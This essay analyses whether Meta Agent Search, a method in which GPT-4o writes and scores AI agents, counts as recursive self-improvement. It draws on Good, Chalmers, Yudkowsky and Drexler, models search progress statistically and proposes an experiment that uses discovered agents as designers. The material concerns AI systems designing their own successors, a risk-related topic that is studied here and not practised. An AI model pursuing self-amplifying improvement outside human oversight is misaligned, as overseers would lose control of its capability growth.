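Meta Agent Search keeps writing better AI agents, but the program that writes them is the same at the end of a run as at the start. People disagree about whether this counts as recursive self-improvement, partly because writers have used the term for several different processes and partly because they disagree about facts that could be measured.

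### Four versions of the idea

In the classic argument, published in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument requires the machine to build successors that are better than it is at building machines, but doesn't require it to rewrite itself.

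*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes a chain of AI systems, each designing a more intelligent one. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each AIₙ then creates AIₙ₊₁, which is more intelligent by at least δ. If every system in the chain can build the next one, intelligence eventually rises far above the human level. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

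Chalmers names several ways this thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. With those numbers, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

He also restates the argument in a form that is easier to apply to agents because it doesn't use a general notion of intelligence. It requires a "self-amplifying" capacity G, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. If another capacity H, which people care about, correlates with G, then H will grow too. For Meta Agent Search, H could be skill at school mathematics and G could be skill at designing agents. The search selects for H, so whether G also rises depends on how closely the two are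 related.

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished the object level, which contains the products, from the meta level, which produces them. Natural selection made cats and butterflies, but their genes hardly ever changed how natural selection works (sexual reproduction is one of the exceptions). People have built science and technology with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases the products improved faster and faster because each new one made others possible, while the process that designed them hardly changed. Yudkowsky expected a very different result if an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing.

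In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Eric Drexler objected to the assumption that a single self-modifying agent would drive recursive improvement. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and AI can take them over one at a time. If the resulting tools lead to better AI techniques, and those lead to better tools, the technology improves recursively even though no tool edits itself. Drexler described this improvement as "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

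These writers disagree about whether anything has to rewrite itself, but in all four accounts the products must contribute in some way to further design.

Recent papers often use the term more loosely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by Roman Yampolskiy that separates "weak" recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves performance within a fixed algorithmic framework, from the "strong" kind, in which it improves its ability to improve. The paper's example of the weak kind is neural architecture search, in which a program tries out designs for neural networks. Hu and colleagues model agent design on that field, so Meta Agent Search would qualify as weak. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) places its own system in the same tradition, although its language model and improvement procedure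 stay fixed and only the agent's memory components change.

### Four tests

It is more useful to split the question into four:

1. Do the products improve?
2. Do the products feed back into design?
3. Does the ability to design improve?
4. Does the rate of progress rise?

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A shoe factory can make better shoes every year without using any of them to make shoes, while a lathe factory can use its new lathes to build the next ones. In Yudkowsky's examples, progress speeds up with hardly any change in the designer. A designer that is getting better may also make slower progress because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

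Meta Agent Search does produce better agents, at least in mathematics and reading, though the gains were smaller in later reruns than in the original paper.

According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the transition to self-modifying agents happens when the system keeps a modified agent that takes part in the next cycle of improvement. Meta Agent Search keeps discovered agents in an archive, but they take part in the next cycle only as code that GPT-4o reads and partly copies. The search never runs a discovered agent to design anything.

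There is no good evidence that the designer gets better at designing agents. It could improve only through the archive, which brought no measurable benefit when other researchers tested it.

Progress also shows no sign of speeding up. In reruns, the best agent tended to appear early, and a designer that never learns would be expected to make slower and slower progress.

### "The designer never changes"

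On a strict view, Meta Agent Search isn't self-improvement, because nothing in the system improves itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model's weights and the scaffolding around them. It defines self-improvement as a process in which the agent uses signals from its own runs to make lasting changes to these components. After 30 iterations of Meta Agent Search, the designer, GPT-4o, has the same weights, instructions and loop as before. The agents that improve are other programs, which ran on a different model in the original experiments. Even if iteration 20 produced an agent that was very good at designing agents, the search would score it on exam questions, add it to the archive and continue with the original designer.

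The original paper supports this view. Hu and colleagues leave a self-referential version to future work, which implies that the published algorithm is not self-referential.

It is unclear what counts as part of the meta agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent's harness as everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including its memory stores. The archive is a memory store in the ordinary sense, since the program writes each result to it and GPT-4o reads it before the next design. If the archive is part of the meta agent, the meta agent changes during a run, and the change lasts as long as someone keeps the file.

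The strict view is still right that the designer's weights, instructions and code don't change. But a growing archive could make the same GPT-4o a better designer, depending on how GPT-4o uses it.

### "AI is designing better AI"

The broad view is that if human work on agents was part of AI progress, an AI system that does the same work contributes to it too. Researchers spent years inventing agents such as Self-Refine and LLM Debate, and GPT-4o now invents agents for about $300 a run.

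On this view it shouldn't matter that GPT-4o stays the same. Drexler points out that developing a capability means building a system that provides it, which need not change the system that does the building. When new code automatically replaces old code, people may call it self-modification if they find it convenient to treat the process as internal to the system. But a separate development service could deliver the same upgrade, and Drexler thinks that would usually work better, because the service can combine data from many copies of the system and test the result before release. A definition that requires a program to rewrite itself would exclude this case for a reason unrelated to how fast AI improves.

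Hu and colleagues also write in their safety discussion that automated agent design could accelerate the development of artificial general intelligence beyond what manual approaches allow. They argue that publishing the work is still beneficial, partly because other researchers will learn that anyone with paid access to a language model can build such a search without expensive hardware.

Meta Agent Search is hard to count as recursive self-improvement because it never uses the agents it produces as designers. Those agents solve grid puzzles, answer questions about a passage and work out school mathematics problems. Chalmers describes a chain in which each system creates the next, but in Meta Agent Search GPT-4o creates all 30 agents, so the chain stops after one step however long the search runs.

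Drexler's version is more permissive, but it still requires the improved technology to be used in further AI research. An agent that finds bugs in training code could meet that requirement, while one that solves word problems in ten languages doesn't. Meta Agent Search automates one task that AI researchers used to do by hand. That is a step towards Drexler's loop, though programming tools have also been automating parts of researchers' work for decades.

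The search would be building up unused design ability if agents that answer exam questions well also tend to be good designers, which in Chalmers' terms means that H and G rise together. But even among coding agents, whose task overlaps most with designing agents, an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be. There is less reason to expect agents that are good at school mathematics to be good designers.

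### "The archive changes what the designer does"

On a third view, the program is fixed, but its growing record of earlier work counts as a partial form of self-improvement. GPT-4o draws on this record when it writes new agents, so an agent can help with later designs even if it performs badly and can't design agents itself.

People improve in much the same way. Nobody has rewritten the human brain, but writing and the scientific method let each generation start from what earlier ones learned. Yudkowsky accepts that such inventions affect the meta level, though he considers their effect on the brain shallow compared with the brain's own contribution. In this analogy, the archive is GPT-4o's scientific literature and the weights are its brain. It would be odd to deny that a research team had become better at research just because its members' brains hadn't changed.

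An archive of earlier designs can change new ones without improving them, because it can pass on bugs and habits, such as designing committees of experts, as well as good ideas. In the evidence so far, GPT-4o did no better with all its earlier designs than with none of them. That result covers only one model from 2024, four benchmarks and 30 iterations, so a newer model might well benefit more from the same archive.

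A more direct test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could save the archive after 0, 10, 20 and 30 iterations, then have the same meta agent write 20 new agents from each saved version without adding them to the archive. The researcher would then compare the average scores. If the average rose from one version to the next, the search would be getting better at design, and the partial view would be correct. If the average stayed the same, the archive would just be a record of results that didn't help the meta agent design better agents.

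### What an unchanging designer can achieve

A search can make steady progress even if its designer learns nothing. Suppose the score of each design is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of n designs is then μ + mₙσ, where

mₙ = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

taken over all x. Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x.

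| Designs | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain per extra design since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | – |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |

The best score keeps rising, but by the last row each extra design adds about a thirtieth of what it added at first.

Such a search would also appear to have breakthroughs. The nth design is the best so far with probability 1/n, so a run of 25 designs sets an average of

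1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25 ≈ 3.8

records. Hu and colleagues write that the ARC search "progressively discovers" high-performing agents. A best score that climbs in a few sudden steps is what we would expect from 25 independent attempts too, so it is no evidence that the designer is learning.

The parallel search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, where new designs can't influence each other, comes very close to these assumptions. The published scores also make it possible to check the normal curve. On MGSM, the best agent averaged 56.2 on the training questions and the best 15 agents averaged 39.8. If these were the best of 30 draws from a normal distribution, its mean would be about 30 and its standard deviation about 13. The best five should then average 48.5 and the best ten 43.5. The actual figures were 48.4 and 43.4, and the predictions for the other three benchmarks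 are also within half a point. (This checks only the better half of the designs. The worse half probably looks less normal, because broken agents pile up near zero.)

With this mean and standard deviation, the expected top training score is about 62 for 100 designs and about 72 for 1,000. At roughly $10 a design, the extra 900 designs would cost about $9,000. Part of the ten-point gain would be luck with the training questions, since the parallel search's winners did worse on the test.

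Learning from the archive could break the assumption of independent draws in either direction:

- It could raise the mean. Suppose the first 100 designs teach the designer enough to raise the average of later ones by one standard deviation. The best of the next 100 would then lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the original mean, higher than the best of 1,000 independent draws.
- It could make the designs too similar. If the scores of any two designs had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 30 would lie only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of eight independent designs.
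- It could lower the mean, if GPT-4o copies mistakes along with ideas.

Determining which of these happened requires comparing early designs with late ones, because the shape of the final scores isn't enough to tell. For the search that reads its whole archive, a normal curve also fits the top MGSM scores to within a point.

For the same reason, a plateau is weak evidence about its cause. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) hypothesises that searches with a fixed designer stall because the designer keeps diagnosing failures in the same way and can't revise its method. That may be true, but the calculation predicts a slowdown even for a designer without this limitation.

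### Every system has a fixed part

One objection is that no system can change everything. Even a rewritable meta agent runs on a frozen language model, with tasks and scoring that people chose. If having a fixed part disqualifies Meta Agent Search, it seems to disqualify every other system too. Adding another designer on top doesn't help, because, as Zhang and colleagues note in *Hyperagents*, a meta-meta agent that improves the meta agent would itself be fixed, and so on without end. They avoid this regress by letting one program edit itself.

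"Fixed" is a matter of degree, but what the fixed part does also matters. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a self-improving AI would still depend on fixed machine code, or at least on fixed laws of physics, but argued that these would not be doing the optimising. For example, a chip that runs a design program doesn't determine which designs the program tries.

By this standard, Meta Agent Search is close to one end of the scale, because GPT-4o and its fixed instructions make every design decision. A rewritable meta agent is somewhere in the middle, because it still relies on a frozen model for its reasoning. In their transfer test, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the editable part matters by replacing it and keeping the model the same. They found a large effect, though the initial meta agent's poor prompt probably exaggerates it.

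Chen and colleagues center their main distinction on the evaluator. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, and nothing external anchors the process. They find that nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind. Meta Agent Search is clearly bounded too.

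Meta Agent Search's fixed evaluator shouldn't count against it much. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide improvement, from formal verifiers, which can prove that an answer is correct, down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement. A system that could change its own evaluator could also raise its score without improving, so it makes sense to keep the evaluator fixed even if the designer can change.

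### People can replace the designer

Another objection is that GPT-4o is only a setting in the program, so anyone can get a better designer by switching to a newer model, and can do so again when the next one comes out. Newer models have proved better at designing agents for software work. Over several years, the designer of Meta Agent Search therefore improves a lot, even if it stays the same during each run.

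That is true, but the search doesn't cause the improvement. A laboratory trained the newer model, which would have been just as good without Meta Agent Search. Any self-improvement loop would therefore be in the laboratory rather than the program, and would depend on whether AI helps to build the next AI.

Designing better agents does count as recursive self-improvement. In an essay cited by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. This fits Drexler's account well, because Claude doesn't have to edit its own weights while it writes the code, and the improvement goes through an organisation of people, programs and computers that produces a successor.

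A share of code is not a measure of speed, though. Suppose writing code used to take half of the researchers' time and AI has made that half ten times as fast. The research as a whole would then go

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The essay identifies choosing which problems to work on as the part where AI still falls short. At the far end of the scale it describes, agents design and train their own successors.

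Meta Agent Search could become part of a recursive self-improvement loop without any change to its algorithm. A laboratory could use it to search for agents that write training code or check experiments, and those agents could then help build the model that serves as the next designer. Whether the algorithm contributes to recursive self-improvement therefore depends partly on what people use its agents for. In the published experiments, they used them to answer test questions.

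### The missing experiment

An experiment could show whether the discovered agents have any talent for design. A researcher could give a discovered agent the meta agent's prompt as its task and treat the answer as the code of a new agent. The experiment would have three steps:

1. Run the usual search with the original designer, M₀, and pick the discovered agent with the best validation score.
2. Use that agent as the next designer, M₁, and run the search again to find M₂. Repeat this to get M₃.
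3. Give all four designers the same starting agents and the same budget on a benchmark that none of the searches used. Then measure improvement@30, the gain from 30 new agents.

All the designers would have to call the same language model, or M₁ would be at a disadvantage because it ran on GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4o. The budget should be set in tokens rather than designs, because discovered agents often make many calls. The comparison should also include a version of M₀ that uses the same budget to write several drafts and choose one, because the benefit of extra attempts could otherwise be mistaken for better design.

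The benchmark used in the searches also matters, because an agent selected for school mathematics may have instructions about mathematics in every prompt and might not return working Python. A coding benchmark would give the experiment a better chance of success. The most direct choice would be to score each candidate by its own improvement@k, so that the search selected for design ability from the start. *MetaSkill-Evolve* similarly distinguishes a skill's current performance from its "meta-productivity", the rate at which its branch of the search produces stronger descendants.

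Selecting for design ability would cost about ten times as much as an ordinary run. Testing one agent costs about $10, so measuring improvement@10 for one candidate designer would cost about $100, and a search over 30 candidates would cost about $3,000.

The final comparison would also need many repeats, because the same designer can get quite different results between runs. If scores had a standard deviation of five points, which is within the range El and colleagues found on MGSM, five or six runs per designer would usually be enough to detect a ten-point difference. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 44 runs per designer, which would cost about $13,000 for each designer at $300 a run.

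The pattern across the four designers would be more informative than any single score. Suppose M₀ achieves a gain of 10 points.

| Gains of M₀, M₁, M₂ and M₃ | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | Agents that are better at the task are no better at design. |
| 10, 14, 14, 14 | The first replacement was a useful upgrade, but it didn't lead to further ones. |
| 10, 14, 16, 17 | Design ability improves with diminishing returns, as Chalmers thought possible. |
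| 10, 14, 20, 29 | Each designer improves on the last by more than the one before it did. |

The last two patterns would be recursive self-improvement in Good and Chalmers's sense, on a very small scale, and only the last would be self-accelerating. The transfer test in *Hyperagents* comes closest to this experiment, but it compared an initial designer with evolved ones at a single later point. That comparison can show that design ability has improved, but at least three points are needed to see whether the steps are growing or shrinking.
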